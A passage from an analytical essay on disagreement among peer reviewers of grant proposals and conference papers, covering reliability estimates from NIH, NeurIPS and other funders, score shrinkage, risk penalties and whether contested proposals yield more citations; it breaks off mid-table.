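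Jung and colleagues think that a single strongly negative review can get a high-scoring paper rejected, while one or two enthusiasts can get a low-scoring one accepted. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if meta-reviewers considered only the average. Averages differ within each band, and the scale allows more variance near its middle. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible variance is 19.25 at an average of 6.5 but only 8 at an average of 9. So in the high band, the papers with the most variance will tend to have the lowest averages, which makes them more likely to be rejected anyway. In the low band, they will tend to have the highest averages, which puts them closest to acceptance.

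The middle band largely avoids this problem because the largest possible variance is 20 at an average of either 5 or 6. The odds ratio there is close to 1. A rank correlation, which extreme values affect less, is stronger at −0.105. I read this as weak evidence of a small penalty for disagreement among borderline papers.

A meta-reviewer can impose such a penalty unintentionally. Suppose one subtracts a quarter of the standard deviation from the average score to account for disagreement. Four 7s still count as 7, but 8, 8, 6 and 6 now count as 6.75, so with a cutoff at 6.9 only the first paper gets in. Nobody does this arithmetic, but treating one hostile review as a reason for caution has the same effect. That caution may be justified, since the hostile reviewer may be right. Reviewers' comments do seem to matter. Among papers in the middle band, Jung and colleagues found acceptance rates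 of 18.8% when the comments were mainly negative in tone, 32.6% when mainly neutral and 35.4% when mainly positive. Some of that gap may again reflect differences in the average score.

One of Johnson and Proudfoot's experiments avoids the problem by keeping the average rating fixed. According to Erman's newsletter article *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, investors were 18% more likely to invest in a product when its reviews varied little than when they varied a lot. Johnson says people take disagreement as a sign of risk and do not realize that new ideas normally get mixed reviews. Scientists awarding grants may behave differently from investors choosing products.

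If they behave the same way, contested proposals are penalized when their ratings are combined, and following the mean score would prevent that penalty. This matters at NIH, where institutes no longer rely on paylines and staff now see a sentence on how far the panel agreed. Staff could use that information for or against a contested application.

### Why the studies might disagree

One obvious difference is the raters. The medical school's evaluators all worked at one university, had published an average of about 100 papers each, and answered a single question about a proposal's impact. Their training may have been similar enough that they reacted to strange ideas in the same way, usually with doubt. Film critics and members of the public have less reason to agree with each other.

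However, Johnson and Proudfoot's explanation also implies that scientists should disagree more about work outside their own field, where they have fewer reference points. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this either. Their estimate of a, the effect of distance on the size of the errors, was −0.21 with a standard error of 0.17. So unfamiliarity alone does not seem to have increased disagreement among these researchers.

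The studies also differ in the range of novelty they covered and how they measured it. The *Shark Tank* study compared the two ends of the range and dropped more than half of the pitches in between, which makes a difference easier to detect. Its participants judged novelty for themselves, while the medical school study counted new pairs of keywords. A proposal can contain many such pairs without seeming strange to anyone, which would make any link between novelty and disagreement harder to detect.

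The evaluators' task may also have mattered. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers heard about specific threats to a project's completion and had to decide how much to deduct for them. The medical school asked its evaluators about the impact of early ideas described in short proposals, so they may have had less occasion to disagree about feasibility. If reviewers disagree mainly about risk, novel proposals would get split scores only when reviewers can see the risks and have to decide how much to lower the score for them.

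Differences in average ratings could also explain some of the extra disagreement about novel films and pitches. If audiences rated conventional films near the top of the scale and unusual ones closer to the middle, ratings of the unusual films could vary more. Mestdagh and colleagues propose dividing each spread by the largest spread possible at that average. Doing so here would show how much of the extra disagreement remains.

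## How much of the disagreement is noise?

A large part of the disagreement is probably noise, but the studies so far don't establish how much. They show that two reviewers often give the same proposal very different scores, but provide much less evidence about why. The reviewers may hold different and defensible views about what makes good research, or one of them may have been in a generous mood that day.

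Some differences in scores are noise, which comes from chance, mood or a reviewer's general severity and carries no information about the proposal. Others reflect principled disagreement, based on stable judgments the reviewers could state and defend. Rewarding split scores makes sense only if a good share of the splits are principled.

### What a score is made of

We can write the score that one reviewer gives one proposal as a sum of five parts:

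score = m + q + s + v + e

Here m is the average of all scores, and q is how far above or below that average reviewers in general would rate the proposal. The reviewer's severity, s, is how much they mark every proposal up or down. Their particular view of this proposal, such as a lasting doubt about its method, is v. Finally, e is chance variation on the day, including the effects of tiredness and the quality of whatever they read just before.

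The term q, usually called the proposal's quality, measures only what reviewers have in common. If they all undervalue a strange idea, as Capecchi's reviewers did, their shared mistake counts as low quality in the model.

When each reviewer scores each proposal only once, the scores don't distinguish v from e. Suppose a reviewer's score is two points lower than the proposal's quality and the reviewer's severity would predict. The reviewer may have a lasting objection, or may have had a bad day. A second score from the same reviewer could show which, but adding more reviewers would not, because each brings a new v and a new e.

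In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) follow Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in calling variation in s, v and e "level noise", "pattern noise" and "occasion noise", respectively. But calling variation in v "pattern noise" assumes that a reviewer's particular view is noise, which is the point in dispute.

### A worked example

Suppose the variance of scores is 1.0 for proposals, 0.5 for severity and 1.5 for the rest (v and e together). The reliability of an average is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between proposals. It is also the correlation we should expect between the averages of two separate groups of reviewers. With k different reviewers for each proposal,

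reliability = 1.0 / (1.0 + (0.5 + 1.5)/k).

For a single reviewer this is 0.33. For three it is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. (If the same three people scored every proposal, their severity would not affect the ranking, and the reliability would be 0.67.)

If the reviewers score the same proposals again some months later and 0.9 of the 1.5 does not recur, the remaining 0.6 may be principled disagreement. Two scores from the same reviewer for the same proposal would then share 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 of the total variance of 3.0, so they would correlate at 0.7. Scores from two different reviewers of the same proposal would correlate at only 0.33.

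In this example, only 30% of the variance between reviewers of the same proposal could reflect principled disagreement. Three scores also give a very poor estimate of how much reviewers in general would disagree, which makes it hard for a funder to identify contested proposals. Suppose every proposal were equally divisive, with normally distributed scores and a true variance of 2.0 between reviewers. About one proposal in ten would still show a variance above 4.6 by chance, and another one in ten would show a variance below 0.21.

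### Agreement among NIH reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues imitated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), from the same project, reports how well reviewers agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Panel members had come to agree with one another without moving closer to other panels' views, so agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that a panel has found the better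 proposals.

The finding of no agreement probably exaggerates the problem. NIH had eventually funded all the applications in the study, some of them after revision (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). Reviewers find it harder to agree on a ranking when the weak applications are missing. In the worked example, if the variance between proposals fell from 1.0 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the correlation between two reviewers would fall from 0.33 to 0.05. Using data from the full range of submissions to NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021, *When zero may not be zero*) showed that estimates of agreement from a narrow band of quality will often be zero.

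Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* They analyzed scores from 412 scientists for 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each proposal. Half of the proposals had won funding at the first attempt. The others were unsuccessful first versions of projects that NIH later funded, so this sample also lacked the weakest applications. They estimate that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.5.

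Reviewers were especially unreliable in judging significance and innovation, and most reliable in judging the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agree more about the investigator because they can count an applicant's publications and grants. If so, a funder could increase agreement by favoring established scientists.

### Agreement in real competitions

Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, studied 4,144 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, with 15,047 reviews on a six-point scale. The correlation between two reviewers' scores was only about 0.2, yet a single negative review could cut a highly rated proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%. If much of that review is noise, much of the drop is due to bad luck.

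The Norwegian study by Hesselberg and colleagues is larger and more recent. Its main analysis covers 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the average score from 0.50 to 0.65. Differences in reviewers' severity seem to matter little, since adjusting every reviewer's scores for leniency or harshness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. The rest could be noise or principled disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues say their measure cannot separate the two.

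*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), a large study of a European research scheme, found much better agreement, with experts mostly giving the same proposal similar scores. But scores can be close together and still be unreliable. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers differed least also had the lowest reliability, because most of its applications got similar scores, which left little to tell them apart.

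### Sending the same work to two committees

Another way to measure inconsistency is to repeat the whole review with different people. Cole, Cole and Simon did this in 1981 with 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation. According to Jerrim and de Vries, about a quarter of the decisions would have changed with a different set of reviewers, compared with half if the decisions had been random.

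NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has run two larger experiments of this kind, with finished papers instead of proposals. In each, the organizers randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

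| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 disagreement figure includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the figure is 26.6% without them.

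The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Funders who support only the top tenth of proposals may have the same problem.

### How much of one review do other reviewers share?

Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model like the one above to around 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. They estimated variances of 1.28 for papers, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for the rest. Leaving severity aside, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They call this half subjective, but each reviewer scored each paper only once, so it also includes any variation that would appear if the same reviewer scored the same paper again.

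Even this estimate probably makes reviewers look too consistent. Cortes and Lawrence say that it fits the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, because 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is 0.50. But that formula gives the correlation between two single reviewers, and each committee had at least three. For averages of three reviews, the same variances predict a correlation of about 0.75, far above 0.55. With three reviews per committee, a correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single review.

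Huang attributes a similar gap in later data to reviewers on the same committee reading one another's comments and adjusting their scores. Their convergence then inflates a model's estimate of how much they agree about the paper's quality. Comparing separate committees avoids this problem. Huang calculates from the 2021 correlation that a single review has a reliability of 0.26 if committees had four reviewers, or 0.32 if they had three.

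Huang, an independent researcher, also used public scores to simulate second committees for papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. The true figure may be higher, since the same method gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS experiment, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6%.

The next table makes these results comparable. It includes *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), a study of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The last two columns are calculated from the reliability of a single review. A common standard for "good" reliability is 0.75.

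| Study | What reviewers scored | Reliability of one review | Reliability of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH proposals, none of them very weak | 0.08 | 0.20 | 36 |
| Jerrim and de Vries | UK social science proposals | 0.2 | 0.43 | 12 |
| Mutz and colleagues | Austrian proposals | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Norwegian proposals | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 8–14 |
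| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 0.26–0.32 | 0.51–0.59 | 7–9 |

In all of these samples except the NIH one, roughly 20–30% of the variation in single scores reflects judgments that reviewers share. The other 70–80% is some mixture of differences in how harshly reviewers score, principled disagreement and chance.

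### Can low agreement be a good sign?

The philosopher Carole Lee argued in 2012 that low agreement between reviewers may be reasonable. Hill summarizes her two reasons in *Disagreements in peer review*. Reviewers may come from different specialties and notice different things. They may also interpret the criteria differently. For example, one may take "significant" to mean important for theory, and another may take it to mean useful to patients. Hill adds that there would be little point in asking for several reviews if we expected them all to be the same.

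Some evidence supports this argument. In the Norwegian data, specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may be more aware of the questions that divide their field. They may also get the hardest applications. Boudreau and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern at the medical school.

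Lee accepts that even reasonable disagreement can make outcomes arbitrary, because they depend on which perspectives happen to be represented. A stronger objection is that much of the disagreement would not recur if the same reviewers scored the proposals again. If a reviewer would give the same proposal a different score next month, neither their specialty nor their reading of the criteria can explain the change.

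This reply is plausible, but none of the studies above tested it by having the same reviewers independently score the same work again. The second committees at NeurIPS had different members. NIH reviewers score applications twice, but they hear their colleagues' opinions in between.

The best indirect evidence comes from NeurIPS in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of papers with split decisions what the other committee had written, asked them what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits reflected real differences of opinion about a paper's value, while others occurred because one committee had found an incorrect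 proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed.

Perhaps half of the split decisions were noise near the acceptance line. This is a rough guess, since fewer than half of the papers got a response. It also covers decisions rather than scores, and a small difference in scores can split the decision on a borderline paper.

Noise also has an advantage for unusual work. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent reviewer mistakes are better than consistent ones, which could shut out a whole type of paper. In 2021, a paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, but a paper that every reviewer disliked for the same bad reason would have had almost no chance.

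### How to test whether a disagreement is principled

A funder or researcher could use four tests to check whether reviewers' disagreement about a proposal is more than noise. Passing them would not show that the proposal is good.

The most direct way to test whether disagreement recurs is to ask reviewers to score some proposals again after several months, without showing them their old scores. This takes reviewers' time, but a sample of proposals would be enough to estimate how much of the disagreement is stable. Reviewers who remember their first score may repeat it, which would make their views look more stable than they are. Re-rating also can't distinguish a considered judgment from a stable bias. Jerrim and de Vries found that reviewers nominated by the applicants themselves almost always gave high scores, which bore almost no relation to those of independent reviewers. The nominated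 reviewers might well give high scores again, but the funder would learn little about the proposal from them.

**Does the disagreement follow from the reviewer's field or stated views?** Before they see any proposals, reviewers could say where they stand on the disputed questions in their field. For example, if those views explain the disagreement, reviewers who doubt that experiments on mice reveal much about depression should give lower scores only to proposals that rely on such experiments. This test requires a questionnaire and many scores per reviewer. Wellcome's *Identifying outstanding research proposals* describes a related project to find out whether statistical models can capture how reviewers reach their judgments. The Norwegian study found that reviewers' age and gender made little difference to disagreement, but age and gender are poor proxies for scientific opinions. The test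 would miss an insight that only one reviewer had, and it would count loyalty to a school of thought as principled disagreement.

Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, complain that studies of agreement usually look at reviewers' scores and ignore the reasons behind them. Comparing the reasons properly takes experts who can tell whether two reviewers have raised the same objection. Forscher and colleagues tried a simpler method, counting words of praise, criticism and so on, and found almost no consistency between reviews of the same proposal. But word counts cannot show what a reviewer objected to. The reasons may also fail to explain the scores. Pier found that each reviewer was consistent in turning the number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did it, so two could list the same flaws and give very different scores. Some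 reviewers may also choose a score first and think of reasons afterwards.

**Does the disagreement survive the correction of factual errors?** If one reviewer says that a proof is wrong or that someone has already done the experiment, another expert can check. The funder can then share the answer with all the reviewers and ask for new scores. Reviewers should score privately, because discussion could pressure them to agree. Checking takes time and money, and it works only for claims that someone can settle now. In 1980, for example, no fact-checker could have shown Capecchi's reviewers that they were wrong about his third project.

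## Can it be rational to mark down an unfamiliar idea?

Yes, because even a reviewer with no prejudice against new ideas should trust a high score less when scores of that kind are unreliable. But the true value of an unfamiliar idea may also be unusually uncertain, which is a reason to rank it higher if a few large successes make up most of the value of research.

### Why a high average deserves a discount

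The proposals with the best scores tend to be both good and lucky. Some scored well because their reviewers happened to be generous, so on average the top-scoring proposals are weaker than their scores suggest.

We can calculate how large the correction should be. Suppose the true values of proposals follow a normal distribution with mean M and variance T. Each of k reviewers gives a proposal its true value plus an independent error, which averages zero and has variance S. If x is the proposal's average score, the best estimate of its value is a weighted average of M and x. The weights are the inverses of the variances, 1/T for M and k/S for the reviews:

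estimate = (M/T + kx/S) / (1/T + k/S)

Multiplying top and bottom by TS and rearranging gives

estimate = M + w(x − M), where w = kT/(kT + S).

The funder should keep only a fraction w of the proposal's distance from the mean, where w is the reliability of the average score. In most of the peer review studies above, that reliability was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for three reviewers. At a reliability of 0.5, a proposal that scores two points above the mean is probably only about one point better than average.

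The correction can change the ranking only if w differs between proposals, as it does when reviewers judge some less reliably than others. For example, if M = 5, T = 1 and three reviews average 8, then S = 1 gives a w of 3/4 and an estimate of 7.25, while S = 4 gives a w of 3/7 and an estimate of 6.29. So if reviewers are this much less reliable about unfamiliar ideas, a funder should rank the unfamiliar proposal lower even though its scores are just as good.

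However, the same correction raises low scores. With three reviews that average 2, the estimate is 2.75 if S = 1 and 3.71 if S = 4. Unreliable reviewing is a reason to move all scores toward the mean, but it should not lower the average for unfamiliar ideas as a group. Boudreau and colleagues similarly argue that if knowing little about a proposal's subject only made evaluators' judgments noisier, their scores would be no lower on average. Noise can't explain the lower scores that the most novel proposals seem to have received at the medical school. Either those proposals were worth less, or the evaluators marked them down too far.

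A correction that is fair to unfamiliar ideas on average can still cost them funding, because it raises the scores of the weakest ones and lowers the scores of the strongest. When funders can support only the top tenth of proposals, the weakest ideas still go unfunded, and some of the strongest may fall below the cutoff.

### Averaging scores that reviewers have already discounted

Reviewers may make this correction themselves by withholding a top score when they feel unsure. Each reviewer would be acting sensibly, but averaging their scores can then discount an unfamiliar idea too much.

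A reviewer with only one impression should keep the fraction T/(T + S) of that impression's distance from the mean. But the errors of several reviewers partly cancel, so a funder who could see all their impressions should keep a larger fraction. The table continues the example, with M = 5, T = 1 and impressions that average 8.

| | Reliable reviews (S = 1) | Unreliable reviews (S = 4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
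| Best estimate from 3 reviewers | 7.25 | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Best estimate from 20 reviewers | 7.86 | 7.50 | 0.36 |
| Average of scores that reviewers have already discounted | 6.50 | 5.60 | 0.90 |

The unfamiliar idea ends up about as far behind as it should with three reviewers, but two and a half times as far behind as it should with twenty. The extra gap is an aggregation penalty because no reviewer made a mistake in scoring. An NIH panel has about twenty voters, but most of them rely on the same few readers, so their errors cancel much less than is assumed in the table.

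### When uncertainty should raise a proposal's rank

Ranking by the best estimate makes sense if a project's worth rises in a straight line with its value on the scale. If research has heavy-tailed payoffs, we need a different calculation. Suppose a project of value X pays off e^X, so that each extra point multiplies the payoff by about 2.7. After the reviews, X still has some uncertainty around the estimate, with variance

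V = TS/(kT + S).

This uncertainty increases the expected payoff. A project that is equally likely to turn out one point better or one point worse than expected will pay either 2.72 or 0.37 times as much, which averages 1.54 times. For a normal distribution, the exact result is

log of expected payoff = estimate + V/2.

| Three reviews averaging 8, with M = 5 | w | Estimate | V | Log of expected payoff |
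|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, S = 1 | 0.75 | 7.25 | 0.25 | 7.38 |
| T = 1, S = 4 (less reliable reviews) | 0.43 | 6.29 | 0.57 | 6.57 |
| T = 4, S = 4 (less reliable reviews, and true values that vary more) | 0.75 | 7.25 | 1.00 | 7.75 |

In the second row, the unreliable reviews leave slightly more uncertainty than in the first, but they also make the high score less believable. The second effect is larger, so the expected payoff is less than half that of the first row. In the third row, ideas of this kind vary so much in value that a score of 8 is believable again, and much uncertainty remains. The expected payoff is about 45% higher than in the first row.

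Uncertainty about an idea's true value therefore earns a bonus, but unreliable reviewing does not, except for proposals with an average score below M + T/2. For those, noise increases the expected payoff because it makes the poor reviews less believable, though few such proposals come near a funding line. If worth rises in a straight line instead, the bonus disappears, and the first and third rows tie at 7.25.

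Someone who calls an idea "too uncertain" could mean that its value is hard to estimate or that its results could vary widely. Disagreement among reviewers is mostly evidence about how hard the value is to estimate, so on its own it doesn't justify a bonus. To learn how widely the results could vary, a funder would have to know how much the results of similar projects have varied.

### Reasons to think funders are too cautious

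Funders can take risks that would ruin a scientist. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a funder supports many projects whose chances of success are largely independent. A scientist who spends five years on a project with a 10% chance of success will probably have nothing to show for it, and may have to close the laboratory. A funder with 100 such projects can expect about ten successes, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 30,000. That chance is so low only if the projects don't all rely on the same doubtful method.

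A failed project can also be useful to other laboratories, which may avoid repeating it or learn from it what to try next. The scientist who ran it gets little credit for this, but a public funder has reason to count the benefit.

Despite these advantages, decision-makers may have stronger reasons to avoid failure than the public does. Committees and officials answer to politicians, who may prefer steady results to a string of failures and an occasional triumph. Azoulay and Greenblatt also point out that a bold project that failed and a poor project can look the same afterwards, because neither produces a publication or a product. An official who funded the bold one can't easily prove that it was a good bet, and nobody blames officials for rejecting a project that would have led to a breakthrough.

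Some insiders have said that funding agencies may discourage risky research. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) quotes Carl Leopold, a former aide to the director of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), who told Congress in 1979 that the agency's program directors were under pressure to avoid longer shots. Raynard Kington, while acting director of NIH, said that the system was very good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged research that could transform a field. Rejected applicants often complain that reviewers are too conservative, and we should discount their complaints because they have an obvious motive. Stanford argues that the complaint deserves more weight when it comes from the people who run the system. These are still opinions about how agencies behave, and they don't show how much caution would be right.

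A funder could reasonably keep its main program cautious and take risks elsewhere. NIH has separate awards for high-risk research, but in 2021 they made up only 1.4% of R01-type awards by number and 1.8% by funding.

### Is the penalty on risk at NIH larger than it should be?

Some risky projects aren't worth funding, so lower renewal rates for risky grants don't show that NIH is too cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for two signs that NIH penalizes risk too heavily.

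They first argue that a funder should be most tolerant of risk where it knows least about what a project could achieve. In the model above, this is where T is large. The penalty on risk should therefore be smaller for novel areas of research and for investigators without much of a track record.

Instead, the penalty was often larger for more novel grants. Pivoting was measured by the share of keyword pairs that were new to the investigator. When that share rose by 0.1, the renewal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points for grants of below-median novelty and by 2.5 points for more novel ones. The penalty for standing out from other grantees was nearly twice as large for the most novel tenth of grants as for the rest. But for the two measures of risk that use citations, there was little sign of a steeper penalty, and none among the most novel grants.

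New investigators also faced a steeper penalty on most measures. The penalty for standing out was about 80% larger for them than for others. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face no penalty for standing out, but the sample contained few of them and the other measures showed no clear difference.

In the estimates that split grants at the median, safer novel grants did better at renewal than equally safe conventional ones. This advantage shrank to about zero for the riskiest grants, so risky novel grants did about as well as equally risky conventional ones.

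The steeper penalty may also have an innocent explanation. Investigators who enter a new topic in a fast-moving field may be working too far outside their expertise, as may beginners, so panels could be responding to a lower chance of success. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier research is more important when it succeeds, which would partly offset the lower chance of success. They acknowledge that the evidence for this tradeoff is limited and that it has exceptions, such as the Human Genome Project, which was both very likely to succeed and very valuable.

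### What the patents show

The second sign comes from patents. Azoulay and Greenblatt borrow an argument that the economist Gary Becker made about discrimination. If an employer hires only the best applicants from one group, those it hires will outperform its other employees. Similarly, if NIH sets a higher bar for risky grants, the risky grants it renews should do better than the safe ones.

They counted how often patents cited the papers from renewed grants. The table shows how these counts differ from those for grants in the middle of each measure of risk, with their estimates converted into percentages. The last two columns also adjust for the number of papers and the standing of the journals. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

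| Measure of risk | Lowest decile | Highest decile | Lowest decile, adjusted for output | Highest decile, adjusted for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | −19% | +46% | +64% | −1%* |
| Disruption | −51% | +115% | +14%* | +55% |
| Pivoting | −39% | +36% | −32% | +66% |
| Standing out | −34% | +16%* | −16% | +25%* |

Before the adjustment, riskier grants have more patent citations on every measure of risk. After it, grants that score as riskier on the extreme-outcomes measure have fewer, probably because grants with many papers tend to score as riskier on that measure and also attract more patent citations. The results for pivoting are the most robust.

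A more serious problem is that Becker's argument is about cases that barely pass, while these figures are averages. Suppose a panel renews every grant worth at least 6. The safe grants are worth 5, 6 and 7, and the risky ones are worth 2, 6 and 10. The renewed safe grants average 6.5 and the renewed risky ones average 8, although the panel applied the same bar to both. If risky research produces a few very large successes, we should expect this gap even from a fair panel. A better test would compare risky and safe grants that only just won renewal, but the public data don't include the scores needed to find them.

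Patents also measure usefulness to industry, which is only part of what NIH pays for. As a check, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at what the renewed grants produced in their next cycle. Investigators who had pivoted published fewer papers, but those papers received more citations.

I read both signs as weak evidence that NIH penalizes some risks too much, mainly when investigators move into new topics. We can't tell from either how large the excess penalty is.

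### Most unfamiliar ideas may be worse

The calculations so far used the same mean, M, for familiar and unfamiliar ideas. If unfamiliar ideas are worse on average, a reviewer should mark them down even when the reviews are perfectly consistent. Boudreau and colleagues concede that the most novel ideas may be worse on average.

A lower mean can cancel the bonus for uncertainty. In the payoff table, the comparison between the first and third rows depends on how much lower M is for the more uncertain kind of idea. With M = 4, the more uncertain idea's figure is 7.50, still above the familiar idea's 7.38. With M = 3, it drops to 7.25, below the familiar idea's. The two are equal when M is 3.5. So a funder needs to know how good unorthodox proposals typically are, which the usual anecdotes about neglected geniuses don't show.

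Applicants' enthusiasm is a poor guide too. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that overconfidence may lead scientists to propose projects with too little promise for their risk, and they conclude that funders might be justified in holding risky projects back. The problem could be worse for unorthodox ideas. If twenty scientists consider an idea and nineteen decide that it won't work, the funder hears only from the twentieth, who probably overestimates it most.

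The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended conservative review on similar grounds in 1962. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, describes Polanyi's view that a project's merit depends on its scientific value, plausibility and originality. The more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible. Polanyi accepted that strict review would sometimes reject a good original project, because he thought this was necessary to keep out "cranks and dabblers".

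The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks this loss is too great, since missing a rare major discovery does far more harm than funding some projects that come to nothing. He and Polanyi disagree largely about how often unorthodox projects succeed and how much a success is worth. If an ordinary project is worth 1 and a successful unorthodox one is worth 50, funding unorthodox projects is the better choice when more than one in fifty succeeds. Polanyi could accept the value of 50 and still be right if only one in five hundred succeeds.

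### Ideas that nobody has thought of

Stanford bases his argument for more unorthodox research on the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence at the time supported those alternatives well. He concludes that today's theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

Some philosophers reply that modern science is larger and better connected, so it should be better at finding alternatives. Stanford thinks it is worse at finding them, because scientists have become less free to pursue them. In the early nineteenth century, many scientists were wealthy amateurs who could study what they liked. Later, professional scientists needed their colleagues to approve their results. Since the Second World War, most have also needed a panel's approval before they can start. Large collaborations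 have made younger scientists even more dependent. Between 1980 and 2002, the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first NIH research grant rose from 36 to 42.

This history shows that scientists have more reason to conform than they used to, but not that they produce fewer unorthodox theories. Science is also open to far more people than it was in the age of gentleman scientists, as Stanford acknowledges, and this should bring in new ideas. The rising age of grant winners could have other causes, such as longer training.

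Stanford also cites an experiment by Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. Part of that reaction could be rational. A reviewer who has good reason to doubt a treatment should still doubt it after one favorable study. But doubt about the treatment is no reason to think the study was badly done, and a reviewer who lowers the study's rating because of it makes it harder for any evidence to change researchers' minds.

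Stanford concedes that funding more unorthodox research means funding more research that achieves nothing. He thinks whether this is worthwhile depends partly on scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén attributes to Stanford the argument that if the central parts of a theory are approximately true, radically different alternatives are probably false, so a realist has little reason to encourage scientists to develop them. In the model, this means realists should set a low M for proposals that contradict a well-established theory. The argument is much weaker in fields that have no such theory.

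Avin's work suggests another reason to fund unfamiliar ideas, even if each one looks like a poor bet. He simulated a research field as a landscape in which every point is a possible project, neighboring points are similar projects, and height represents the importance of the results. Each scientist completes a project, moves to the highest neighboring point and competes with newcomers for the next grant. Simulated peer review judges each proposal by the results of similar past projects. When the landscape was large, peer review produced significantly fewer important results than funding schemes that chose some projects at random.

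Avin explains that explorers matter more when a small community has a lot of territory to cover, and that peer review favors scientists who follow others. The formulas earlier in this section leave out the benefit of exploring, because they count only a project's own payoff and not what its results would reveal about similar projects. But Avin's simulation also leaves out the main reason for screening proposals. Every scientist in it is equally capable and completes every project, so random selection never funds one of Polanyi's cranks.

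## Do contested proposals turn out better?

Nobody knows whether contested proposals turn out better. The main study of research grants found no sign that they do, but it followed only proposals that had won funding and could easily have missed a few extra breakthroughs. Studies of papers have given mixed results, and most have the same weakness.

### The study of funded applications

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined the 227 projects that won funding out of 2,063 applications (11%) made to the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006. A median of ten reviewers scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and funding depended on the average score. Ten scores give a much better measure of disagreement than the three that many funders collect.

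The projects produced 805 papers, which had 20,313 citations by 2014. Barnett and colleagues added up each project's citations, adjusting for the age of the papers so that 1 is average. They then estimated how the logarithm of this total varied with the mean score, the year of review and disagreement, measured by either the standard deviation of the scores or their range (the gap between the best and worst).

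They tried eight curves for each variable and kept the combination that fitted best, so the coefficients are hard to interpret directly. The last column of the table shows the result of their equation for a typical project.

| Measure | Form in the model | Coefficient (95% interval) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, m | 1/√m | 5.9 (2.6 to 9.1) | A mean of 1.5 instead of 2.0 multiplies citations by 1.9 (1.3 to 2.7) |
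| Standard deviation, s | s³ | 0.7 (−1.3 to 2.7) | A standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0 multiplies them by 1.1 (0.85 to 1.4) |
| Range, r | 1/√r | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.8) | A range of 2.0 instead of 0.5 multiplies them by 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) |

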